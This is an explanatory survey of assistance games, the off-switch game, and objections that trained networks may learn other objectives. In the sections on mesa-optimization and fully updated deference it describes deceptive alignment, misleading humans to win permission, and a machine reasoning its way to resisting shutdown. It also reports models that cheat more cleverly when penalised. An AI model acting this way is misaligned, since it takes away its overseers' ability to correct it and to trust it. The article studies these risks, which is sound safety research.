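# Whether trained neural networks can embody assistance-game objectives

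## Assistance games, the off switch and trained networks

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without a full statement of what the person wants. The machine and the person act in the same world, and a single reward function scores them both, but only the person knows that function, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Since its score depends on getting the person's wishes right, the machine has a reason to watch, to ask, and sometimes to leave a decision to the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the model its best-known form. The paper offers it as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of building autonomous systems whose actions serve the people around them.

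The worry behind it goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. In a textbook example that the Berkeley group repeats, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The robot correctly maximizes its reward function, so the mistake is in the function the designer wrote.

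Most AI systems today are neural networks, which engineers train rather than build by writing down an objective, uncertainty about that objective and a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Whether a trained network can have the motivations that an assistance game describes is a separate question from whether the game's mathematics is sound, and answering it requires some account of both the game and the training.

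### The game

An assistance game has a set S of world states, a set of actions for the human, another for the machine, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one and is the hidden quantity that determines what the human wants. The reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) assigns a number to each combination of state s, human action a_H, machine action a_R and reward parameters. A prior P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

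The game begins with a draw of θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step the two observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. In some versions, including the one in Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human moves first so that the machine can respond within the same step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy may depend on θ, but the machine's can depend only on what it has observed so far. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the expectation is over the prior and chance events.

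The parameters θ can encode almost any goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that, in a programming task, they could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. θ can also change over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats a repeated version of the game in which each round has its own θ, the assistant sees only the human's action, and the whole sequence of preferences is settled before the first round.

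The Berkeley group named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) after an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A robot that watched someone every morning could learn that the person wants coffee, but if it adopted that reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's objective is the human's reward from the start, and the robot learns how to serve it. Hadfield-Menell, interviewed by the podcast host Daniel Filan, described CIRL as the simplest case of a wider family of assistance games. Lazarski and Fisac, like Laidlaw and colleagues, treat CIRL and assistance games as the same model.

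In an example from the CIRL paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. With no evidence, the robot's mean estimate of θ is ½. A batch of 90 identical items is then worth 45 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should make the mixed batch. Now suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, two paperclips when it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below ⅓. Its mean estimate of θ falls to 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average. Averaged over the human's three possible choices, watching her raises the expected worth of the robot's output from 50 to about 67.

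The human also gains by teaching. If θ = 0.49 and she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The robot would then make 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. In the best equilibrium she therefore makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, though if she considered only her own items she would do so only at exactly ½. The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. Both are worthwhile because the human and the robot share the reward.

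### The assistance POMDP

Finding the best pair of policies means planning for both players, and no engineer can program the human half. A more practical approach is to take the human's behaviour as given and find the machine's best response to it. This requires a human model, π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action in each state for each θ. With this model, the human becomes part of the machine's environment, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that acts over time without seeing the whole state. The full state here is the pair (s, θ), of which the machine sees only s. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the assistance POMDP and credit the result to Shah and colleagues (2020).

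An exact solution does two things at every step. First it updates the belief b(θ), the machine's current probabilities over the reward parameters, by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

Values of θ under which the observed action was likely gain probability, and the others lose it. Then the solution picks an action by expected value, counting both the immediate reward and what a better belief will be worth later:

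V(s, b) = max over a_R of E[ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ],

where s′ and b′ are the next state and the next belief. The second term is the one that makes questions worthwhile. A question may earn nothing now, but it sharpens b′, and a sharper belief leads to better actions. For the original two-player game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and this belief, so that the machine can discard the rest of the history.

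A robot's update about the human's goal depends as much on its model of the human as on the human's action. Lazarski and Fisac show this with a robot that helps a human build one of two block shapes. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only best move for the first shape, while for the second shape placing it at the side or on top is equally good. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2 and expects the human to act as a perfect builder working alone. When she places a block at the side, the likelihood of that move is 1 under the first shape and ½ under the second, so the robot's belief in the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = ⅓. The robot still favours the second shape and builds it, and the human has no move that would have prevented this. A robot that models the human as choosing moves partly for their effect on the robot interprets the same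 move differently, and in the class of games that Lazarski and Fisac study it identifies the goal after a single move.

A common model treats the human as noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value under θ and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random, so her behaviour carries no information about θ. As β grows, her choices concentrate on the best actions.

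Assistance games can rarely be solved exactly, because the machine must plan over every belief it might come to hold. Lazarski and Fisac consider the problem intractable in general, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible values of θ.

### The off-switch game

A machine that is uncertain about its reward function, but can learn nothing more about it, behaves exactly as it would if the average of the candidate functions were the true one. The uncertainty affects its behaviour only when some event could resolve it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very small case of this kind, in which the event is a human's decision whether to switch the machine off.

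The off-switch game uses a calculation to address a dispute over whether machines would resist being switched off. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. But the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any objective, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. Some in the field replied that a machine would resist only if somebody programmed it to.

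The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves before the human and has three options. It can act at once, by disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same setup in standard game-theoretic terms, with Nature first drawing U and the machine's belief being a distribution over Nature's possible draws. U plays the part of θ in the assistance game.

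A rational human lets the action through only when U is above 0. (At exactly 0 her choice makes no difference.) Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, that is, max(U, 0). Two averages over the machine's belief are enough for the whole result:

P = E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good;

N = E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad.

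Every U is its positive part minus its negative part, so acting at once is worth E[U] = P − N. Switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth P. The better of the two alternatives to waiting is worth max(P − N, 0). If P is at least as large as N, that alternative is to act, and waiting beats it by P − (P − N) = N. If P is smaller than N, the alternative is to switch off, and waiting beats it by P. Either way,

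gain from waiting = min(P, N).

Neither P nor N can be negative, so the gain can't be either. It is zero only when P or N is zero, which means the machine is already sure that the action does no harm or sure that it does no good. In every other case, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

If the machine rates an action as worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, then P = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and N = 0.1 × 50 = 5.

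| Option | If U = +10 (probability 0.9) | If U = −50 (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 9 |

The gain from waiting is 9 − 4 = 5, which is min(9, 5). The machine is 90 per cent confident that its action is good, and its own best guess is that it should act. It still does better to wait, because the human vetoes the action in exactly the cases where that guess is wrong. If its confidence were 99 per cent, N would be 0.01 × 50 and the gain would shrink to 0.5. If the bad outcome were −100 and its probability again 0.1, N would be 10. The machine's best guess would then be to switch itself off, and waiting would be worth 9 more than switching off, which is all of P.

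Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The human's choice gives the machine information about the sign of U before anything irreversible happens. The result requires that choice to be related to U. If a coin flip operated the switch in the example, waiting would be worth 2 and acting would be worth 4, so the machine would do better to act. Likewise, the chance that lightning might trip the switch gives the machine no reason to leave it enabled. The choices of a human who sometimes presses the wrong button still carry some information about U, but with enough error the gain from waiting can be negative.

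They plotted the gain for a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve and found that the gain grows with the width of the curve and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfectly rational human, so it is indifferent to whether it waits.

### What the result takes as given

The proof is short because it starts from a given list of the values that U can take. In the example, if the list lacked −50, N would be 0 and the machine would have no reason to wait, however harmful the action was. In a larger game the list is Θ, the space of objectives, and it must contain every objective the human might have.

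In the off-switch paper, a designer also supplies the machine's probabilities, based on what the designer has learned, perhaps from market research, about how much the action is worth across the population of customers. The designer could make the machine more inclined to wait by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the machine is most useful on average when its uncertainty matches that of the correct Bayesian calculation. Adding uncertainty beyond that point makes the machine more deferential but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

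The human model is a third input. The basic result uses the simplest possible model, a person who knows U and never errs. The update from prior to belief must also be exact. This is trivial in the one-round game, since a human who lets the action proceed shows that U is not −50, and the probability of +10 goes from 0.9 to 1. Over many rounds, it is the computationally demanding calculation that the assistance POMDP requires.

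The last input is easy to overlook because it is part of how the machine is defined. The machine chooses whatever has the highest expected U, where U is value to the human and the expectation uses the belief just described. The theorem applies to such a machine but doesn't cover how to build one. Hadfield-Menell made much the same point in the interview with Filan, calling assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He supposed that a system built directly on them would combine some form of Bayesian inference about objectives with some form of policy optimization, and he thought the inference methods of the time were not good enough for systems powerful enough to pose a threat.

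### How training selects a network

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input might encode a sentence or the position of blocks in a game, and the output might give a probability for each possible next word or next move. The output for a given input depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Large systems have billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

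To train a neural network, a program draws a batch of example inputs, runs the network on them and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. This is called gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is w times the input, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the output is 2 and the slope of the loss is −16. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. The next step moves w to 2.92 and the output to 5.84. The program approaches w = 3 without being given that value. Large networks are trained the same way, but with vastly more weights and examples, and with no known right value for any one weight.

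When there is no right answer for each input, training can use rewards. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, the training program records the reward that follows, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Today's chat assistants usually go through both kinds of training. They learn to predict text, then to imitate good replies, and then to produce replies that human raters prefer. The last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

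An assistance game can also supply the examples and the score. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Their program drew a goal house from a collection, and a fixed human model built towards it. The network's input included the blocks and the human model's moves but not the goal, which was used in the loss that adjusted the weights. The researchers wrote the game, chose the houses, made the human model and specified the loss, but they did not write the resulting program, which is the trained weights. Gradient descent kept those weights because they scored well on the houses drawn during training.

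A trained network, unlike a hand-written program, can therefore have a different objective from the one its engineers wrote. The training objective is the reward or loss that training optimizes, and a person can read it in the code. The learned objective is the goal, if there is one, that best explains the network's behavior, especially on inputs unlike those in its training data. Some networks may have no such goal, only a collection of habits that no single aim explains. Suppose that engineers train a network on thousands of off-switch games, and that in every game where the action might do serious harm, the input happens to mention a supervisor. One network might learn to wait when its estimate of N is large, and another might learn to wait when the word "supervisor" appears. Both would behave identically on the training games and earn the same reward, so gradient descent would have no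 basis for favoring the first. Their behavior would differ only on a new kind of game, such as one with serious risk and no mention of a supervisor.

A network is inner aligned when its learned objective matches the training objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a capable network pursues some other goal on new inputs even though the reward in training was correct. A network trained on an assistance game would be inner aligned if maximizing the human's reward, under uncertainty about θ, best explained its behaviour on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

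## The objection that a network may not learn the objective it is trained on

High training scores do not guarantee inner alignment in that sense, and this is the main reason some researchers work on something other than assistance games. Rohin Shah, who worked on assistance games at Berkeley, said in 2022 that he thought they were a very good framework but did not work on them. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work, to come from deep learning with ever larger networks. He argued in five steps that assistance games would not make such a machine safe.

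1. If AGI comes from scaled-up deep learning, training is a search through possible programs for one that does well on the loss.
2. The intelligent thing is the program that the search finds, and the search itself is not.
3. Safety of the assistance-game kind therefore depends on the program that training finds. That program has to stay uncertain about what people want and narrow the uncertainty by watching them.
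4. Training constrains the program's behaviour only on the inputs used in training.
5. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs. Some of them reason as an assistance game prescribes, and others do not.

An engineer who trains a network on an assistance game and sees it play well therefore cannot tell which sort of program she has. Shah added that trying to fix this leads back to questions that other alignment researchers already study.

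Shah made his argument conditional on AGI coming from scaled-up deep learning, which is an empirical question. He would have been keen on assistance games if progress seemed to come from explicit planning or search. Where a system's intelligence lies is also an empirical question, and the answer can differ between systems. If a chess program uses hand-written code to search many moves ahead and a network only to judge positions, much of its skill comes from the hand-written code.

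No experiment is needed to show that training constrains behaviour only on training inputs, because the training program computes the loss from those inputs alone. Many different rules can fit them. For example, a rule that answers yes or no based on ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs. If training covers 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) give the right answer on all 1,000 and differ only on the remaining 24.

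The number of rules that fit the training data doesn't make a bad rule likely. If gradient descent drew at random from all of them, networks would almost never work on new inputs, but they often do. Which of these rules gradient descent tends to find is an empirical question that Shah's argument leaves open. The argument therefore shows that a network with a high assistance-game score could still turn out badly, not that it will.

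The step about what safety requires is conceptual, and someone could dispute it. On familiar inputs, good habits would serve a person as well as careful reasoning about her wishes. But when a new person does something that nobody did in training, Bayes' rule still gives a sensible update, provided the human model covers what she did, while a habit may produce any response.

Training puts some pressure on a network to reason in the right way. A network that cannot see the goal, like the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, must infer it from the person's moves to score well. But an accurate estimate of what someone wants can serve any aim. A salesman may use his understanding of a customer's wishes to sell her something she will regret. Shah's third step requires a program that both infers a person's wishes and acts for that person's sake, and a good score on familiar inputs is weaker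 evidence of the motive than of the inference.

### Three places where the objective can sit

The phrase "a network with an assistance-game objective" can mean different things, and Shah's argument does not apply to all of them equally.

The objective can be part of the loss, as it was when Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant. We then know what the objective is, but it only determines which weights training selects. After training, the code that computes the score no longer runs and the network's outputs depend only on its weights and inputs, so the objection applies in full.

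The objective can instead be put in an explicit module of ordinary code that updates the belief and picks the action with the highest expected value, as in the assistance POMDP. Networks may supply some of its inputs, such as the probability of each human action. The off-switch result then holds for whatever beliefs the module has, because the module compares acting, switching off and waiting. Shah's objection does not apply to this decision rule, though it can apply to the networks that supply its inputs. Shah also doubts such designs because they need explicit probability distributions over enormous spaces of possible rewards. Researchers lack good techniques for that, and he expects AGI to arrive before they find any. Some hybrid designs try to avoid this difficulty by keeping only part of the calculation outside the network.

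Finally, the objective can be something the network has learned. Its weights would then encode something that works like a belief about θ and something that works like a preference for the person's reward. Engineers cannot write these in directly or simply find them by inspecting the weights. Training with an assistance-game loss is one way to try to produce them, and the objection is that it may fail.

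Part of the disagreement comes from confusing these cases. Both sides can be right about the same system, because researchers who say that deep learning can solve assistance games are usually talking about the loss, while critics who say that it cannot make a safe assistant are usually talking about the weights.

### Mesa-optimization

The worry that a trained system might pursue a goal of its own is older than Shah's argument. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave it much of its current vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search was run by the person who designed it, so the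 cap itself is not an optimizer.

Many trained networks are like the bottle cap in this respect. An image classifier makes few errors because training selected it for that, and it generally performs no search of its own. But training might also find a network that does search, because searching helps with the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. They call the training objective the base objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good performance.

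In Hubinger and colleagues' main example, a network learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things get identical scores in these mazes. When the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the door-seeker still finds a door, but the red-seeker navigates competently to a red object instead. They call the red-seeker pseudo-aligned because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data. A robustly aligned network's mesa-objective would also agree with the base objective on new data.

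Assistance games also have proxy objectives that match the intended one during training. In the off-switch game, a rational, well-informed human lets an action through exactly when U, its value to her, is positive. "Do what is good for the human" and "get the human to let the action through" therefore lead to the same behavior in every training game. The two objectives diverge once a network can affect what the human believes about the action. A network that seeks permission would then benefit from a misleading announcement, and the human's veto would no longer protect her.

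Hubinger and colleagues warn that the safety properties of a base objective may not carry over to a mesa-optimizer. This matters for assistance games because their appeal is that the safety properties follow from the objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case they call deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the base objective well enough to pursue it as a means to some other end. Testers would see such a network accept the off switch throughout training, as the theorem predicts, but the network would not be accepting it for the reason the theorem gives.

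"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective, which the network uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by watching the network. The mesa-objective differs slightly from the learned objective defined above, which is closer to the behavioural objective because behaviour defines both. Shah's argument depends on neither. A network that runs no search and has only a collection of habits can also fail to be an assistant on new inputs, although it is probably less dangerous than one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

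The maze is a thought experiment, but later experiments have produced wrong goals of this kind in trained networks. Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness and produced people who sometimes decide to have no children, though they say the analogy won't survive close scrutiny. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, draws a more general conclusion from recent language models in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

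### Whether the game only restates the problem

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raises a different objection that would apply even if engineers could install any program they liked. An assistance game describes a machine that starts out uncertain about the right goal and updates towards it as evidence arrives. Ngo argues that specifying an update rule that reliably converges on a good goal is the original problem of specifying a good goal in another form.

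Suppose a machine watches someone eat cake every evening after she has said that she would like to eat less of it. If its human model treats her choices as the best guide to her wishes, the machine will conclude that she wants cake. If the model allows for weakness of will, the same behavior is evidence that she wants help to stop. More data of the same kind will not show which model is right. The designer has to specify how behavior counts as evidence of wishes, and a mistake there leads the machine to the wrong goal no matter how carefully it updates.

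Shah largely accepts this. He has called assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and compared them with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In his view, neither proposal explains how to build such a machine. The restatement still has some merit, because a rule for learning values from evidence could be much shorter than a full description of those values. Ngo's complaint would be much weaker if someone produced such a rule and showed that it worked.

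Ngo's and Shah's criticisms require different work. Better theories of human choice would help with Ngo's, but they would not ensure that a network trained with those theories used them on new inputs. Shah's criticism would be easier to answer with a reliable way to control what networks learn, though the designer would still need something worth teaching.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine waits for the human because the human has information it lacks. A machine that has learned everything it can from people may therefore have no reason to wait. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference, and they think it means that uncertainty about goals cannot keep a machine under control.

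The decline in caution has a precise form. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the point that a machine's caution depends on how much it expects to learn about its reward function . The standard measure of what a machine learns in one step is the divergence between its new and old beliefs:

information gained = Σ new b(θ) × log₂( new b(θ) / old b(θ) ), summed over θ.

With a finite list of goals, the machine's total expected information gain cannot exceed its initial uncertainty. A machine that starts with eight equally likely goals has 3 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to learn at most 3 bits about θ, however long it runs. The expected gain per step must therefore shrink towards zero, and the incentive to watch and ask shrinks with it.

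An example shows why critics think the trouble begins well before the learning ends. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to each of three goals being the human's true one. It scores 100 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. People would score 60 if they shut the machine down and carried on by themselves.

| Option | Expected value to the machine |
|---|---|
| Pursue its best guess at once | 33 |
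| Accept shutdown and leave people to it | 60 |
| Study people at a cost of 5, then pursue the goal they reveal | 95 |

Shutdown is attractive compared with acting on a guess, so the argument for uncertainty seems to work. But if the machine can learn before acting, shutdown is worth 35 less than staying on. The machine can foresee this at the start, so it has a reason to resist the switch even while it is uncertain. A designer might try to keep it uncertain forever by making human behaviour uninformative about the goal. But then the machine would also learn nothing from people's choices at the switch, and it would pursue whatever did best on average across the three goals.

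Shah replies that, if the machine's model is right, people should want this behaviour. The 95 is real in that case, and people would lose by settling for 60. He compares the machine to the parent of a toddler who, in a rage, may wish its parents dead. Parents who acted on that wish would not be serving the toddler. In *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* he described the resulting machine as one that "would be aligned but not corrigible", where "corrigible" means that it lets people correct it or turn it off.

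He also expects such a machine to be very patient before it commits itself. If it has a billion years in which to do good, a thousand years of study takes only a millionth of that time, so the study is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest. The machine is therefore unlikely to settle hastily on the wrong goal, provided the true goal is among those it considers and its model of humans is correct.

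This result depends on that last condition. Suppose the human's true goal is a fourth one that the designer left out, and pursuing the three listed goals does nothing to advance it. The table doesn't change, because the machine computes it from its own beliefs. The machine still expects 95 from staying on, but staying on is actually worth 0 to people, and shutdown would have been worth 60. In an illustration from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The humans argue that it should let them shut it down because they know the colour. It asks them for the colour, and after they answer, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

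The objection about deference thus reduces largely to the objection about misspecification. This is limited help to defenders of assistance games, because people want an off switch mainly to protect against specification errors, and the uncertainty in an assistance game protects only against errors that the designer has already listed as possibilities. Shah agrees that there is less room for error in the human model if the machine cannot be switched off.

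Fully updated deference is nevertheless a separate issue from his objection about learned programs. It concerns a machine that runs the assistance-game calculation correctly. A trained network might never do so, because it might never have had the uncertainty or the motive.

### What proponents have answered

Shah divides the alignment problem into two questions, what an AI system should do in theory and how to make it do that. He treats assistance games as an answer to the first and deep learning as an answer to the second, so he sees no conflict in combining them. He and several colleagues have used deep reinforcement learning to solve assistance games. Shah has objected when people attributed to him the view, held by others in the field, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. He thinks the second question is more urgent. He has also remarked that today's chat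 assistants look much like what the theory recommended, though he doubts that the theory did much to bring them about.

Deep reinforcement learning can train networks on assistance games, so the mathematics of these games is compatible with the training method. This does not answer the objection about learned objectives, because a network could score well on the games and still have learned a different objective.

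Hadfield-Menell's claims are modest enough to be compatible with most of the criticism. He told Filan that he did not claim that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his view, the theory helps identify what a good interaction with an advanced system would look like and which research is worth funding, above all better estimates of uncertainty about objectives, but it does not explain how to achieve such an interaction. The weakness he saw in the inference methods of the time is a problem for the explicit inference module. Shah raised the question of whether a network trained without such a module would learn to do the inference inside its weights.

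Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original papers, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded, do not appear to have published a direct reply to Shah or to Hubinger and colleagues in 2023–2026. However, Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, argued that large language models probably acquire goals because they learn to imitate people, who have goals. By Occam's razor, a system trained to imitate a goal-driven system will tend to resemble the mechanism that produced the data. The problem is that the model would pursue those human goals for itself. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, which is a normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine.

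The chatbot's declaration of love is weak evidence, since a model can produce one as part of a role without having any lasting aim. But the argument from Occam's razor, which makes Russell worry about training networks to imitate humans, also supports assistance-game training, though he did not use it that way. If imitation tends to reproduce the mechanism behind the data, then a network trained to imitate an explicit assistance-game solver should tend to acquire something like the solver's belief and motive. How strongly the argument supports this training depends on how strongly gradient descent favours the simplest explanation of its data, which is Shah's open question.

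Russell proposes changing how engineers build AI so that nobody needs to discover a network's goals afterwards. He thinks it is hopeless to take an AI system as given and then try to make it safe, and compares this to being asked to make whatever lands in an alien spaceship safe for humanity. He proposes "well-founded AI", built from parts that people understand and combined in ways they understand. One example is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model of uncertain quantities as code. Engineers could then analyse the whole system as they analyse an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant. In the same talk, he imagined an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for proof that the birds are safe, the industry has none, so it lobbies Congress and gets the regulations removed.

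This avoids Shah's objection by rejecting his forecast about deep learning. That is a legitimate response, but Russell has to show that such systems can compete. In 2024 he said that assistance-game solvers were making progress in Minecraft but were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. He gave a reason for the gap in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster. He said that today's methods train circuits, though programmers gave up wiring circuits as soon as general-purpose computers and programming languages appeared. Researchers train circuits because programs are hard to train. A small change to a program usually stops it from working, so researchers cannot improve it in small steps. He would like to see programming languages whose code improves smoothly under small changes. Training would still be a search for a program that scores well, so Shah's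 fourth and fifth steps would still apply, but a person might be able to read the program that the search found.

Russell's more recent comments concern the objective that people specify. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that OpenAI scrapped a planned release in autumn 2026 after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell called the outcome predictable. He regretted having used the term "alignment" since 2014 because it suggests machines that know exactly what people want, which he considers unattainable. He also repeated that fixed objectives fail once a powerful system acts in the real world. Deception in a trained model could come from a badly chosen reward, as this diagnosis suggests,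 or from a network that learned something other than its reward. Uncertainty about the objective addresses the first cause. In the second case, the network may fail to learn an uncertain objective just as it failed to learn a fixed one.

Russell told ERR Novaator that he wants AI that is never completely certain of its goal. As explained above, permanent uncertainty makes a machine defer to people only if it thinks it can still learn something from them. After a discussion with Russell, Christiano reported that Russell accepts that inferring human values may be hard in the limit, but hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that the best available model of people is good enough at each stage. This is a reply to Ngo and to the problem of fully updated deference, but it assumes that the machine will use the model.

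### Evidence that would move each side

To count against assistance-game training, an experiment would have to rule out misspecification. The researchers would include the true θ among the candidate values, use a human who behaves as the model says, and change something else that should not matter, such as the layout of the world or the way the human expresses herself. If the network stayed competent but pursued something other than the human's reward, or stopped waiting where waiting was clearly worth more, the learned objective would be the likely cause. If the human also behaved in a way the model excluded, a failure would be weak evidence, since an exact solver might fail too.

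Small games are a good test of whether a network has learned the objective, because a computer can solve them exactly. If a network's choices matched the exact solutions across many unfamiliar games, they would be hard to explain as a collection of habits. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found a quantity inside the network that behaved like a belief about θ, edited it, and saw the network's actions change as the theory predicts. That would be evidence about the network's program as well as its behaviour. Even this would show more about inference than about motive, unless the test included cases in which serving the human and earning approval required different actions.

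The most important cases are the hardest to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI really could succeed at going rogue. A developer can check thousands of safe inputs, but to check the dangerous ones directly she would have to give the system a real chance to escape control. A sceptic can therefore accept every good result on safe inputs and still ask how the system would behave on dangerous ones. She might be persuaded by a tested account of why networks generalise as they do, if it had correctly predicted the results of earlier shifts in conditions before anyone ran the tests.

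Some researchers think language models give grounds for optimism. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, says that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately". This would make it easier to write down a space of plausible wishes, and it weakens the old fear that a machine could not grasp them. But a system can understand a wish and still pursue something else, as Christiano's score-seeking models illustrate. Reassurance about Shah's objection would require models that keep serving the wish when ignoring it would earn a higher score, including when they have good reason to think nobody will notice.

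The forecast about deep learning could also be wrong, which would help Russell and which Shah has said would change his mind. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the newest reasoning models combine a language model with classical algorithms that search systematically. If hand-written search supplied most of their ability, engineers would have a natural place to put an explicit belief and decision rule. But Russell described the same models to ERR Novaator as networks that think to themselves before they answer, which would mean that the trained network still does the extra thinking. Researchers could test the two descriptions by removing the hand-written search from a leading system and measuring how much ability remains. Shah would have more reason to return to assistance games if the loss were large, while Russell would have more reason to study what networks learn if it were small or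 if systems made of well-understood parts kept falling further behind.

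## Training a network to play an assistance game

The fullest attempt to have a network play an assistance game is the Minecraft experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues. Earlier experiments mostly used small flat grids on which the human wanted something like lemons or gemstones, and the machine could keep a separate probability for each possible goal. The Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible goals, too many for an exact Bayesian update, so the researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, plans with a learned prediction instead.

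### A building game with a hidden house

The game world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, the human and the assistant can each do nothing, move one location in any of six directions, break a block or place one. This gives each player over 20,000 possible actions, but most are invalid at any given moment because players can reach only nearby locations. The reward parameters θ are a house plan that specifies a block type for every location, and only the human can see it.

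The houses come from an earlier project in which volunteers built any house they liked. Laidlaw's group shrank many of the larger ones to fit the grid and set some houses aside to test the assistant on houses it had not seen in training. The assistant can help because houses follow common patterns. Once the human has laid out a rectangular outline, the assistant can dig the foundation inside it even if it knows little about the rest of the plan. Adding the final decorations takes much more specific knowledge.

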